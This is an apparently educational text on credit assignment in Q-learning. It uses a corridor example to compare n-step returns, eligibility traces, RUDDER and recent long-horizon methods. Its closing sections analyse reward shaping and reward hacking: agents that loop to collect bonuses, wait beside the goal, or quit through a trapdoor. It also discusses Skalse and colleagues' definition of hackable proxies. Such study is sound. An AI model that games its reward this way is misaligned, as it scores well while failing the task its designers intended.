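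Polynomial growth can still be steep. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) describes a hard problem for which the predicted number of iterations grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴ times 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would then multiply the number of iterations by 10,000, and halving ε would multiply it by four. This prediction is for a version of Q-learning that updates every state-action pair in each iteration, so it also leaves out the time needed for exploration.

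### Errors travel back too

The Q-learning update also carries errors back through the stages, and taking the maximum tends to turn random errors into overestimates. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) analyses this effect. Suppose that n actions in a state are equally good, and that each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −e and +e. The errors average out to zero, but the highest estimate exceeds the true value by e(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is a third of e for two actions and two thirds for five. This excess, multiplied by γ, then enters the target for the previous state.

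The bias is smaller when one action is clearly better, because errors are then less likely to change which estimate is highest. In s0 of the corridor, the two true values differ by 0.59, and errors of up to 1 in either direction would raise the expected maximum by 0.12. In s4, where they differ by 1.71, the same errors would raise it by only 0.001. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expect more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in board games, where few are.

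If the agent overestimated every state by the same amount, it would still rank its actions correctly, but the excess can build up along a path. If each update adds an excess u, the total approaches u/(1 − γ), which is 10u for γ = 0.9 and 100u for γ = 0.99. The true differences between neighbouring states also get smaller with distance from the exit. Going forward is worth 1 more in s5 than in s4, but only 0.656 more in s1 than in s0. In a corridor of twenty states, the difference between s1 and s0 would be 0.15.

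Thrun and Schwartz expect learning to fail when the overestimate exceeds this difference, because the values then no longer rise steadily towards the goal. With a final reward of 1 and five actions per state, they calculate that e must stay below 0.065 for a path of ten steps, 0.0094 for sixty and 0.0056 for a hundred. They derive these worst-case limits by assuming that all actions in the next state are equally good and that the agent has already learned the later values correctly.

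Their experiments fit the analysis. A simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and even with the function approximator that worked best, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. One of the neural networks they tried often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no return in the task could exceed 1. In a long task, a low discount factor shrinks the final reward to almost nothing at the start, but raising it lets overestimates accumulate.

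Random rewards cause the same errors in an ordinary table, even without a neural network. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, learned from separate experiences. One set picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. An action overestimated by luck in the first set is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the second, which removes the upward bias.

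The double estimate can be too low, however, because the action that looks best in the first set is sometimes inferior. With the errors assumed above for s0, that action would be "back" about a quarter of the time. On average, the double estimate of the state's value would be 0.15 too low, whereas the ordinary maximum would be 0.12 too high. Van Hasselt proves that the method still converges to the optimal policy and reports that it does well in some settings where Q-learning does poorly.

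### When a neural network replaces the table

A table is impractical for a task such as a video game, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. The best-known early solution was the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind described in 2015. It learned to play 49 Atari games at a level DeepMind called comparable to a professional games tester's.

In a network, all the estimates share the same weights, so an update for one state changes the values of others. The reward no longer has to move back one state at a time, so the binomial law no longer applies. A network that has learned that s5 is valuable may immediately assign a high value to s4 because the two look alike. This helps if similar-looking states have similar values but does harm if they don't, as when two screens differ only by a small key in the corner. Each update also shifts the targets for later updates, because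 the same network computes them. Watkins and Dayan's proof does not cover this case, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table.

DQN uses two devices to keep learning stable. *Experience replay* stores past moves and trains the network on random samples of them, so that successive updates do not all come from the same part of the game. A *target network* is a copy of the network that supplies the values in the targets and stays fixed until the program replaces it with a newer copy. Keeping the copy fixed slows learning. If the corridor agent took its targets from a frozen copy of its table, the reward could move back only one state each time the program refreshed the copy, however many episodes the agent ran in between.

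According to *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation* (2021), the two devices improve stability but do not correct the overestimation. Researchers later added van Hasselt's double estimate to DQN, which reduced the overestimates and raised scores on several games.

Long tasks are still difficult. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* (2026) discusses Seohong Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, which examines whether more data, computing power and time let the algorithm solve harder problems. Park considers longer tasks a greater obstacle than more varied ones, and the notes attribute the difficulty to bias in the targets, which compounds from one bootstrapped estimate to the next. An obvious response is to put fewer estimates between an action and its reward, for instance by updating from several steps of real reward at once.

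## Ways to carry credit back faster

When α = 0.5, one-step Q-learning takes about 12 episodes to learn much of the value of s0, even if the agent always goes forward. Several methods need fewer episodes without changing what the reward stands for. Some apply the same update in a better order, and others include more of the real reward in each target.

### Replaying moves in a better order

An agent that updates its estimates as it moves does so in the least useful order. It updates s4 before taking the exit from s5, so the estimate for s4 cannot reflect that exit until the next episode. If the program instead stores the episode and applies the updates in reverse, the estimate for s5 rises to 5, then the estimate for s4 rises to 2.25, and so on back to s0, which reaches 0.092 after one episode. With forward updates, s0 takes six episodes to reach that value.

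Reversal gives a head start, but learning is no faster afterwards. In Watkins and Dayan's card game, it puts each episode's card for s1 below its card for s0, so a player who tosses heads can continue within the same episode. The player still needs six heads to get from s0 to the reward, but only tails use up an episode. The estimate for s0 after n reversed episodes is exactly the same as after n + 5 forward episodes. Reversal therefore reduces six episodes to one with α = 1, but only about 60 to about 55 with α = 0.1, so it helps little on its own when the learning rate is small.

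The program can also replay a stored episode many times, which takes computing time but no new experience. In the corridor, replaying one episode seven times in reverse works as well as processing seven separate episodes in reverse. If rewards were random, the estimates would drift towards the outcome of that one episode.

Lee, Choi and Chung applied reverse-order updates to deep Q-networks (DQN) in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2019). DQN replays single moves at random, so it may take a long time to replay the move just before a rare reward. Episodic Backward Update draws a whole episode and computes its targets from the last move to the first. Errors also travel back along this chain, so the method uses a *diffusion factor* to mix each newly computed value with the target network's older estimate. On 49 Atari games, it matched DQN's mean score,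 measured relative to human players, with 5% of the experience, and its median score with 10%.

*Prioritised sweeping*, which Moore and Atkeson published in 1993, first updates the states whose estimates would change most. The program records which states lead to which, and keeps a queue of states ranked by the size of that change. When the estimate for s5 changes, the program looks up the states that lead to s5, adds them to the queue and updates whichever state is at the top. It can continue until no pending change exceeds a threshold. Even with α = 0.5, repeated updates can therefore bring the estimate for s0 as close to 5.905 as the designer likes before the second episode begins. However, the program needs an accurate record of the transitions, which is hard to build when states are camera images that never repeat exactly.

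### Using several steps of real reward

An *n-step return* adds up the next n rewards before it relies on an estimate:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, b)

Here sₙ is the state the agent reaches after n moves. With n = 1, this is the ordinary Q-learning target. If the episode ends within n moves, the target is the full return and contains no estimate.

With three-step returns, the exit is within three steps of s3, s4 and s5, so the first episode moves all three estimates halfway to their true values. The estimate for s3 becomes 4.05. In the second episode, the target for s0 is 0.729 × 4.05 = 2.952, so its estimate rises to 1.476. With full returns, the target for s0 is 5.905 from the start, so its estimate reaches 2.952 after one episode. The table gives the estimate for s0 when the agent always goes forward and α = 0.5.

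| Method | 1 episode | 2 episodes | 4 episodes | 8 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, forward order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.853 |
| One-step, reverse order | 0.092 | 0.369 | 1.499 | 4.189 |
| Three-step returns | 0 | 1.476 | 4.060 | 5.697 |
| Full returns | 2.952 | 4.429 | 5.536 | 5.882 |

In the card game, three-step returns reduce the number of heads needed from six to two, and full returns reduce it to one. A fixed n reduces the number only by a constant factor, so a corridor of 600 states would still need 200 heads with three-step returns.

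Longer targets introduce bias when the agent explores, because an n-step target includes the rewards and delays that followed from the agent's actual moves, even random ones. If the agent tosses a coin at every step, its estimate for going forward from s0 would settle around 2.77 with uncorrected three-step returns and around 1.20 with full returns, instead of the correct 5.905. "Forward" still has a higher estimate than "back" in the corridor. In other tasks the bias could reverse the order, for example by making a short route look worse than a long one because a random slip on it carries a large penalty.

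Longer targets also vary more, because they include the randomness of every step they cover. One-step targets replace most of that randomness with an estimate averaged over many episodes.

### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces remove the need to choose a single n. The program keeps a number, the *trace*, for each state-action pair. It sets the trace to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and multiplies it by γλ after every later move, where λ is between 0 and 1. After each temporal-difference error, the program changes every estimate by α × error × trace, so one error can update the estimates for the whole path that led to it. With λ = 0, only the estimate for the latest action changes, as in one-step learning, while with λ = 1 the agent in effect learns from full returns.

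In the corridor, the first nonzero error is the 10 at the exit. By then the trace for s0 has decayed over five moves. With λ = 0.9, the trace is 0.81⁵, or about 0.35, and the estimate for s0 rises to 1.743 after one episode. With λ = 1, the estimate rises to 2.952. A literal implementation updates the whole table after every move, but ignoring traces close to 0 can save time.

Traces have the same bias as long returns. If the agent moves from s0 to s1 to s2 and then explores by going back, any later reward arrives two steps late. That delay should not lower the first move's Q-value, which assumes that the agent acts well afterwards.

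Watkins's version of Q(λ), from his thesis, sets all traces to 0 after an exploratory action, so that no later error reaches the moves before it. The method therefore still estimates the best policy's values, but the traces become short. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the action with the lower estimated value on one move in twenty. The chance that it never does so in the five moves after the first is 77%. In a corridor of twenty states there are 19 such moves, and the chance falls to 38%. Agents tend to explore most early in training, so the traces tend to be shortest when fast credit assignment would be most useful.

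Peng and Williams's 1996 version keeps the traces through exploratory actions. It learns faster, but with a fixed amount of exploration its estimates settle between the values of the agent's actual behaviour and those of the best policy. Kozuno and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that it converges to an optimal policy if the agent's behaviour gradually moves towards the policy its estimates imply. Peng's version is therefore reasonable if the designer plans to reduce exploration over time, but risky if the data come from a permanently different policy.

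Other corrections shrink a trace according to how likely the learned policy is to take the same action. They require the action probabilities under both the learned policy and the policy that chose the actions. If the learned policy always takes the best action, an exploratory action has probability 0 under it, so the correction cuts the trace, as Watkins's method does.

### RUDDER

All the methods so far send the reward back after it arrives. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced, tries to give the reward at the moment the agent earns it. A recurrent network, an LSTM, reads the episode and predicts the total return at each step. Each change in the prediction becomes the reward for the move that caused it. These rewards replace the original one at the end of the episode, and a final reward corrects any error in the prediction.

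Suppose a partly trained corridor agent often runs out of time. The network might predict a return of 2 at the start, 4 once the agent holds the key, 8 once it has opened the door and 10 at the exit. The agent then receives 2 at the start, 2 for the key, 4 for the door and 2 for the exit, which add up to the original 10. If it opens the door but runs out of time, the last reward is −8 and the total is 0. With α = 0.5, the estimate for picking up the key rises halfway to its target of 2 in the first such episode, without waiting for any later state's estimate to rise first.

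Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as each episode's total stays the same. Their method, RUDDER, assumes no discounting. In the ideal case, the expected redistributed reward equals the difference between successive Q-values, so the expected future reward is zero. The agent can then learn Q-values, up to a state-dependent offset that does not affect the choice of action, by averaging immediate rewards. Potential-based shaping also uses differences as rewards, but it adds them to the task reward, whereas RUDDER removes the delayed reward.

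Arjona-Medina and colleagues justify RUDDER partly by claiming that one-step learning needs exponentially more updates as the delay grows, which is not true on a fixed path. They also argue that, with full returns, the number of states a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially. RUDDER has a different difficulty, which is that its rewards change while the network is learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove, because learning may settle at a stable point that is not optimal.

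They tested RUDDER on three artificial tasks, each built to expose a weakness of another method:

- In a grid world, the agent can go and defuse a bomb, which earns 1,000 half the time but only at the end of the episode. Small immediate rewards for moving away from the bomb tempt it to flee.
- In a branching tree, only the first choice matters, but many later random events add to the final reward and obscure its effect.
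- In the third task, only the first two of 20 moves matter. The right pair costs 50 immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately.

Across 100 trials per setting, RUDDER reached 90% of the best expected return in significantly fewer episodes than every method it was compared with. The other methods included Q(λ) with λ = 0.9, full returns and, on the third task, several forms of potential-based shaping. The advantage over Q(λ) appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. These results show that redistribution can remove the specific obstacles it was designed for, but the tasks are not representative of delayed-reward problems in general.

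The Atari results are more mixed. Added to PPO, a policy-gradient method, RUDDER learned faster on 32 of 52 games and had the higher final score on 29. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. The gains were large on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | Delay in frames | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER |
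|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

Each score is an average over only three training runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that the network takes extra time to train, performs poorly on extremely long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards.

Later work found a more basic limitation. The network needs enough successful episodes to learn what success depends on. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, a group that includes three of RUDDER's inventors, addressed this in *Align-RUDDER* (2022). They replaced the LSTM with sequence alignment, a technique from biology, to find the events that a few successful demonstrations have in common. On a Minecraft task that requires a long series of tools to obtain a diamond, their agent occasionally mined one. The method makes better use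 of rare successes, but someone still has to provide the demonstrations.

### Can Q-learning handle very long tasks?

Seohong Park argued in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) that current Q-learning algorithms cannot readily solve problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data and computing power. Park points out that the largest successes of reinforcement learning rely on other methods and come from board games and language models, where fresh experience is easy to generate. This is not the case for robots, so Park considers it important to make Q-learning, which can reuse old data, work on long tasks.

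*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments behind the essay. The *horizon* is the number of steps a task takes. The experiments used *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded moves and does not explore.

One experiment used a "combination lock" with between 256 and 4,096 states, each with its own correct action. It resembles the version of the corridor where a wrong move sends the agent back to the start. As the lock grew longer, a DQN's performance fell faster with one-step targets than with 64-step targets. The two networks had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step network's Q-values were much further from the true values, and the gap widened with distance from the goal. Monitoring only the training error would therefore have missed the problem. Larger networks and lower learning rates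 helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues then used simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded moves, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They compared one-step targets with targets of 25 or 50 steps in the same actor-critic method. They also tested hierarchical methods. One only imitates the data, predicting a subgoal and then the actions that lead to it. Another, SHARSA, proposes several subgoals, picks the one with the highest learned value and imitates the data to reach it. The table shows average success rates.

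| Task and number of recorded moves | One-step | n-step | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons, 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons, 1 billion | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Arranging eight cubes, 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| Humanoid in a maze, 100 million | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% |

On the 20-button puzzle, the one-step method's success rate stayed between 16% and 19% as the data grew from a million moves to a billion. The n-step method's rate rose from 0% to 71%, so longer targets helped only once there was enough data. This supports Park's view that the length of the bootstrapping chain limits learning.

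The cube tasks suggest that this is not the only limit. Longer targets achieved nothing there, while imitation without any learned values did about as well as SHARSA. Park and colleagues attribute this to the separate difficulty of making a single policy learn a very complicated mapping from distant goals to immediate actions. No method mastered all four tasks, and they acknowledge that n-step returns and two-level hierarchies reduce the problem only by a constant factor.

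Work published in 2026 has largely accepted this diagnosis and looked for better targets. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive an approximate law for the error in the value of the first state:

error² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

H is the horizon, L is the average squared temporal-difference error, and A is the average value lost by taking each recorded action instead of the learned policy's. The first term is the accumulated error from bootstrapping, and the second is the bias from following imperfect actions.

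In a task of 1,000 steps with L = 0.01, one-step targets give an error of about 3.2. Using 25-step targets reduces the error to about 1.1 if each recorded action loses 0.001 on average, but raises it to about 9.6 if each loses 0.01. The same n can therefore help or harm, depending on the quality of the data. The law also assumes that one-step errors are noise that partly cancels out. The overestimates that Thrun and Schwartz described are all in the same direction, so they would accumulate faster.

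Xu and colleagues let the length of the target vary. Their program extends a target through a recorded action only if the action's current estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. Otherwise it stops and bootstraps. When the alternatives include every possible action, this amounts to Watkins's cut with λ = 1. Sampling extends the idea to robots, which have too many possible movements to list. On long robot tasks, they report better results than one-step targets, fixed n-step targets and several recent methods, with the same number of targets per update. Most of the targets were only one or a few steps long, which suggests that the gain came from choosing when to extend a target. The rule depends on the estimates ranking actions correctly, which they may not do early in training.

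*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the one-step target and also penalises estimates that violate a lower bound. The best achievable return from a state must be at least what the agent collected over some stretch, plus the discounted best value at the end of that stretch. In the corridor, one successful run shows that going forward from s0 is worth at least 5.905. A run full of detours gives a weaker but still valid bound, so exploratory actions do no harm.

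However, the inequality holds only on average, so a lucky run can produce a false bound. If the exit gave a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, a run that received 20 would suggest a value twice the true one. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* acknowledges this bias. It still reports consistent gains over one-step and n-step targets on two sets of robot tasks, and results at least as good as one-step learning at every noise level tested. Xu and colleagues report that their method does better still, but both comparisons come from the inventors of the methods.

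Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, proposes replacing step-by-step updates with a divide-and-conquer method that estimates the value of a long path from the values of its two halves. A path of 1,024 steps then needs 10 levels of combination instead of a chain of 1,024 one-step updates. The method suits tasks that consist of reaching a given place or arrangement, because the midpoint can serve as the goal of the first half. It is less clear how to apply it to tasks with arbitrary rewards.

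### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how much the agent explores, whether the program can store whole episodes, and how often the agent has already succeeded. None of these methods helps the agent find the first reward sooner or makes up for a state that omits the task's current stage.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Few enough states to list, with known or easily learned transitions | Prioritised sweeping | Needs an accurate record of which states lead to which |
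| Neural network with whole episodes in memory | Episodic Backward Update | Can carry errors back as well |
| Recorded actions close to the best ones | n-step returns | Bias grows as the actions get worse |
| Some exploration, with few possible actions | Watkins's Q(λ) | Exploration cuts the traces short |
| Late reward that depends on a few recognisable events | RUDDER | Needs successful episodes and a second network |
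| Long tasks with recorded actions of mixed quality | Variable-length targets or inequality constraints | New, with little independent testing |
| No success yet | None of these | Needs better exploration, demonstrations or intermediate rewards |

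## What the agent does with different kinds of intermediate reward

An agent that has never reached the exit needs other guidance, which designers often provide through shaping rewards, a term borrowed from animal training. These rewards help only if the agent cannot earn more from them by doing something other than the task. For the corridor, we can calculate how large each kind of shaping reward can be before it changes the best policy.

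### From pigeons to robots

The psychologist B. F. Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. Peterson recounts in *The World's First Look at Shaping* how Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to knock a wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley with its beak. They used successive approximations, in which the trainer first rewards crude versions of the behaviour and then only closer and closer ones.

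The word "shaping" first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article on teaching animals. In one of his examples, a dog learns to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and gives the dog food whenever its head rises above the line. Once the dog does this often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line and stops rewarding anything below it.

Robot researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Colombetti (1994) reported experiments on simulated and real robots in *Robot shaping*, and published a book with Marco Dorigo in 1998. Mataric (1994) proposed *progress estimators* in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*. These functions reward or punish a robot according to its measurable progress towards a particular goal, in addition to the reward for reaching it. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) followed Skinner more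 closely and modelled successive approximations on a mobile robot.

Most later work in reinforcement learning uses a simpler scheme, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes as classical. The agent learns from the *shaped reward*, the sum of the task reward and the shaping reward, but the designer judges the agent by the task reward alone. The shaping reward normally stays the same throughout training.

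Skinner's trainer stops giving food for the lower line once the dog has mastered it, but a program with a fixed bonus for picking up the key still gives that bonus in the ten-thousandth episode. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, says constantly adjusting the rewards may be practical with a pet or a child, but doubts that it is practical or desirable with robots and algorithms.

### A bonus the agent can collect repeatedly

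Suppose the designer adds a bonus b every time the agent moves from s1 to s2 and picks up the key. Moving back to s1 puts the key down, so the agent can collect the bonus every two steps until the episode ends.

An agent in s2 can finish the task, which is worth 10γ³, or 7.29 for γ = 0.9. It can also go back and forth forever. The next bonus then arrives on the second move and another follows every two moves after that, so this is worth

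γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb/(1 − γ²).

Looping is the better choice when γb/(1 − γ²) exceeds 10γ³, which means when

b > 10γ²(1 − γ²).

The break-even bonus is 1.54 for γ = 0.9 and 0.195 for γ = 0.99. A bonus of 1 therefore doesn't change the best policy at γ = 0.9, where looping is worth only 4.74. The designer may have raised γ to 0.99 only to give the distant exit more weight, but at that value finishing from s2 is worth 9.70 and looping is worth 49.7, so the agent's best policy is to stay in the corridor forever.

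This happens because each loop delays the exit by two steps. The delay reduces the exit's discounted value by 19% with γ = 0.9, but by only 2% with γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore loses very little by collecting one more bonus before it leaves, and the same is true after every bonus.

Lowering γ does not solve this in a long task, because it also shrinks the value of the exit. If the exit were 100 moves from s2 instead of four, the break-even bonus would be 0.074 for γ = 0.99 and almost 0 for γ = 0.9. No discount factor would allow a repeatable bonus above 0.075, which is less than 1% of the final reward.

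The size of the bonus also affects which starting states lead the agent to loop. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus between 1.54 and 1.9, an agent that starts at s0 loops at the key, but one that starts in s3 still goes forward to the exit, so a designer who tested only the last few states could miss the problem. Above 2.90, even an agent in s5, one step from the exit, does better by walking back to the key.

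A time limit caps the reward the agent can get from looping, but looping may still be the better choice. With no discounting, a limit of 100 moves and b = 1, an agent that loops from the start collects 50 bonuses for a total of 50, compared with 11 for going straight out. If the state includes the time remaining, the agent can get 58 by looping until move 96 and then leaving on move 100. It would then complete the task in every episode, but take almost seventeen times as long as necessary.

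The agent needs the key to reach the exit, but it can still pick up the key as often as it likes without going there. Parr says to avoid rewarded cycles and notes that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around any cycle should add up to zero. A penalty of b for putting the key down would achieve this here. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) developed the general rule, potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

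### A bonus the agent can collect only once

A simpler repair is to give the bonus only the first time the agent picks up the key in an episode. The state then has to record whether the agent has already received the bonus, or the reward would no longer be Markov.

In the original corridor, a one-time bonus of any size for reaching the key leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent has to pass the key anyway, and going forward is the quickest way to reach it. Once the agent has collected the bonus, the only reward left is the one at the exit.

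This argument depends on the key being on the best route. Suppose that someone has left a window open near the start, and an agent in s0 can climb out through it and reach the exit in three steps without the key. The designer only wants the agent to get out, so the window is the better route. It is worth 10γ² = 8.1. The route through the door takes six steps and is worth 10γ⁵ = 5.905, plus γb for the bonus on the second step. The agent prefers the door when

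b > 10γ(1 − γ³),

which is 2.44 for γ = 0.9.

With a bonus of 3, the agent fetches a key it doesn't need and takes twice as long to leave. This is milder than the loop because the agent still gets out, but it is harder to notice because the designer expected the agent to fetch the key and open the door. The bonus encodes the designer's belief about how to do the task, and the agent may follow that belief even if it is wrong.

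### A reward for staying near the goal

Designers can also reward the agent for being close to the goal, without naming any subgoal. Suppose that the agent has an extra action in s5, "wait", and receives c for each step it waits beside the exit. Waiting forever is worth c/(1 − γ), and leaving immediately is worth 10. Waiting is therefore the better choice when

c > 10(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 the break-even reward is 1, and for γ = 0.99 it is 0.1. The right-hand side is what the agent loses by delaying the exit one step, so if c exceeds it, the agent does best by never exiting.

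Removing the "wait" action raises the break-even point but does not eliminate it. If the agent received c each time it arrived in s5, it could collect c repeatedly by stepping back to s4 and forward again. With γ = 0.9, this would be worth more than leaving if c exceeded 2.11.

An agent that has learned to wait picks up the key, opens the door and walks straight to the exit, but never takes the last step to finish the task. It would still score highly on a measure such as average distance from the exit.

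### A penalty for every step

A designer can give the agent a negative reward for every step, as in Dietterich's taxi task, instead of rewarding it for being near the goal. Waiting and looping then reduce the agent's total reward, which encourages it to finish quickly. But it may find a quicker way to end the episode than completing the task.

Suppose s0 has a trapdoor that ends the episode with no reward, and every move, including the drop through the trapdoor, has a penalty of p. Failing immediately is worth −p. With γ = 0.9, going forward six times is worth 5.905 − 4.686p, where 4.686 is the discounted number of moves. The agent therefore does better by failing immediately when p exceeds 1.60.

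The discount factor has the opposite effect here. With γ = 0.99 the break-even penalty is 1.96, because raising γ increases the value of the exit more than it increases the total discounted penalty along the way. A penalty of 1.8 would make the short-sighted agent give up but leave the far-sighted one on course, whereas a repeatable bonus of 1 diverts only the far-sighted one. Neither raising nor lowering γ therefore makes every kind of shaping safer.

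| Addition to the reward | It changes the best policy when | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable key bonus b | b > 10γ²(1 − γ²) | 1.54 | 0.195 |
| One-time key bonus b, no window | never | – | – |
| One-time key bonus b, open window | b > 10γ(1 − γ³) | 2.44 | 0.294 |
| Reward c for each step beside the exit | c > 10(1 − γ) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Penalty p for each step, with a trapdoor | p > 10γ⁴(1 − γ)/(1 − γ⁵) | 1.60 | 1.96 |

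A separate penalty for failing makes the trapdoor less attractive. If dropping through it added a penalty of 10, the agent with γ = 0.9 would keep going for any step penalty up to 4.32.

Much smaller step penalties can cause problems early in training, when the agent does not yet know the way out. An agent that chooses "forward" or "back" with equal probability incurs the penalty on many more moves and reaches the exit much later. With γ = 0.9 and p between 0.14 and 1.60, completing the task is the best policy, but this agent would do better to drop through the trapdoor immediately. Policy-gradient methods are vulnerable to this problem because they learn from the returns of the agent's current policy.

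If a tabular Q-learning agent's estimates start at 0, penalties push the estimates for actions it has tried below 0, so untried actions look better and the agent keeps exploring. An agent that uses a neural network may lose this advantage because the network can carry the low estimates over to states the agent has never visited.

### When finishing is best but the agent does not learn it

The break-even points show which policy is best under the shaped reward, but not which policy the agent will learn or how soon.

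The agent learns nearby rewards first. Suppose it always goes forward, with α = 0.1. By the binomial law for one-step Q-learning, the exit's value needs six heads to reach s0, while the key bonus needs only two. After 20 episodes, the estimate for going forward from s0 includes 61% of the bonus's value and 1% of the exit's. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, that estimate is 0.61, and 89% of it comes from the bonus, although the bonus makes up only 13% of the true value. Shaping is meant to provide this early guidance, but it also means that for a while the agent's estimates reflect much of the bonus's value and almost none of the exit's.

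If the bonus is repeatable, the agent may never get beyond that period. Take b = 1 and γ = 0.9 again, so that finishing is the best policy, and suppose that the agent is greedy and chooses at random only when its estimates are tied. The first time it picks up the key, its estimate for going forward from s1 rises to 0.1, while both estimates in s2 are still 0. If the agent then happens to go back from s2 to s1, the estimate for "back" in s2 rises to 0.009. Because the agent is greedy, it now goes back every time it picks up the key. Its estimate for "back" climbs towards 4.74, while its estimate for "forward", which should be 7.29, stays at 0 because the agent never tries it again.

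The chance of this happening in the first episode is 4 in 5, since the agent avoids it only by wandering from s2 to the exit without stepping back to s1. If it avoids this, it runs a similar risk in each of the next three episodes, until the value of the exit has propagated back to s2. Only 1 agent in 120 gets through all four episodes. These odds don't depend on the size of the bonus, so even a bonus of 0.001 would trap the other 119. Without the bonus, the same greedy agent would reliably learn to leave.

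Exploration eventually gets the agent out, but it can take a very long time. Each time the agent goes past s2 and returns without finding the exit, it may learn that "back" leads towards the bonus from s3, then from s4 and s5. Once it prefers "back" in all of these states, an agent with ε = 0.1 needs about 305,000 moves on average to reach the exit from s0, compared with 42 for an agent that always chooses between the two actions with equal probability. If its estimates for the loop have settled, "back" from s5 is worth 3.45, and with α = 0.1 the agent has to go through the exit five times before its estimate for "forward" is higher.

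With a bonus of 2, the agent would end up in the same loop, but this time because looping would be the best policy under the shaped reward. Even an agent that had learned to leave would go back to looping if it trained long enough. More exploration or a few demonstrations can get an agent out of a loop that is only temporary, but if the reward makes looping the best policy, better learning only makes the agent loop more reliably.

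A designer who can write a policy that completes the task can compare its shaped return with the return from looping, to tell whether an agent loops because it hasn't learned the best policy or because looping earns more. With b = 1, going straight out from s0 earns 6.80 and looping earns 4.74, so a looping agent has failed to find the better policy. With b = 2, going straight out earns 7.70 and looping earns 9.47, so the designer needs to change the reward.

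### When one reward can safely stand in for another

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the reward given while failing at what the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this is impossible in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with a *proxy*, the reward the agent learns from. In the corridor, the true reward is the task reward and the proxy is the shaped reward.

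Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and the true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and no policy change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return.

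This is a much stronger requirement than having the same best policy. With γ = 0.9 and a repeatable bonus of 1, three policies earn the following returns from s0:

| Policy | Task return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go forward | 5.90 | 6.80 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 1.09 | 2.25 |
| Loop at the key | 0 | 4.74 |

Going forward is best under both rewards. The pair is still hackable, because an agent that switched from coin-tossing to looping would more than double its shaped return while its task return fell to 0.

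Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent may use any stationary policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same return) or both rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that simplifies the true reward by ignoring some distinctions and keeping others is therefore always hackable when all these policies are allowed.

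The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits it. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift these visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, some shift raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

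Skalse and colleagues reach the same result when they consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. The theorem does not rule out potential-based shaping, because such shaping preserves the order of all policies.

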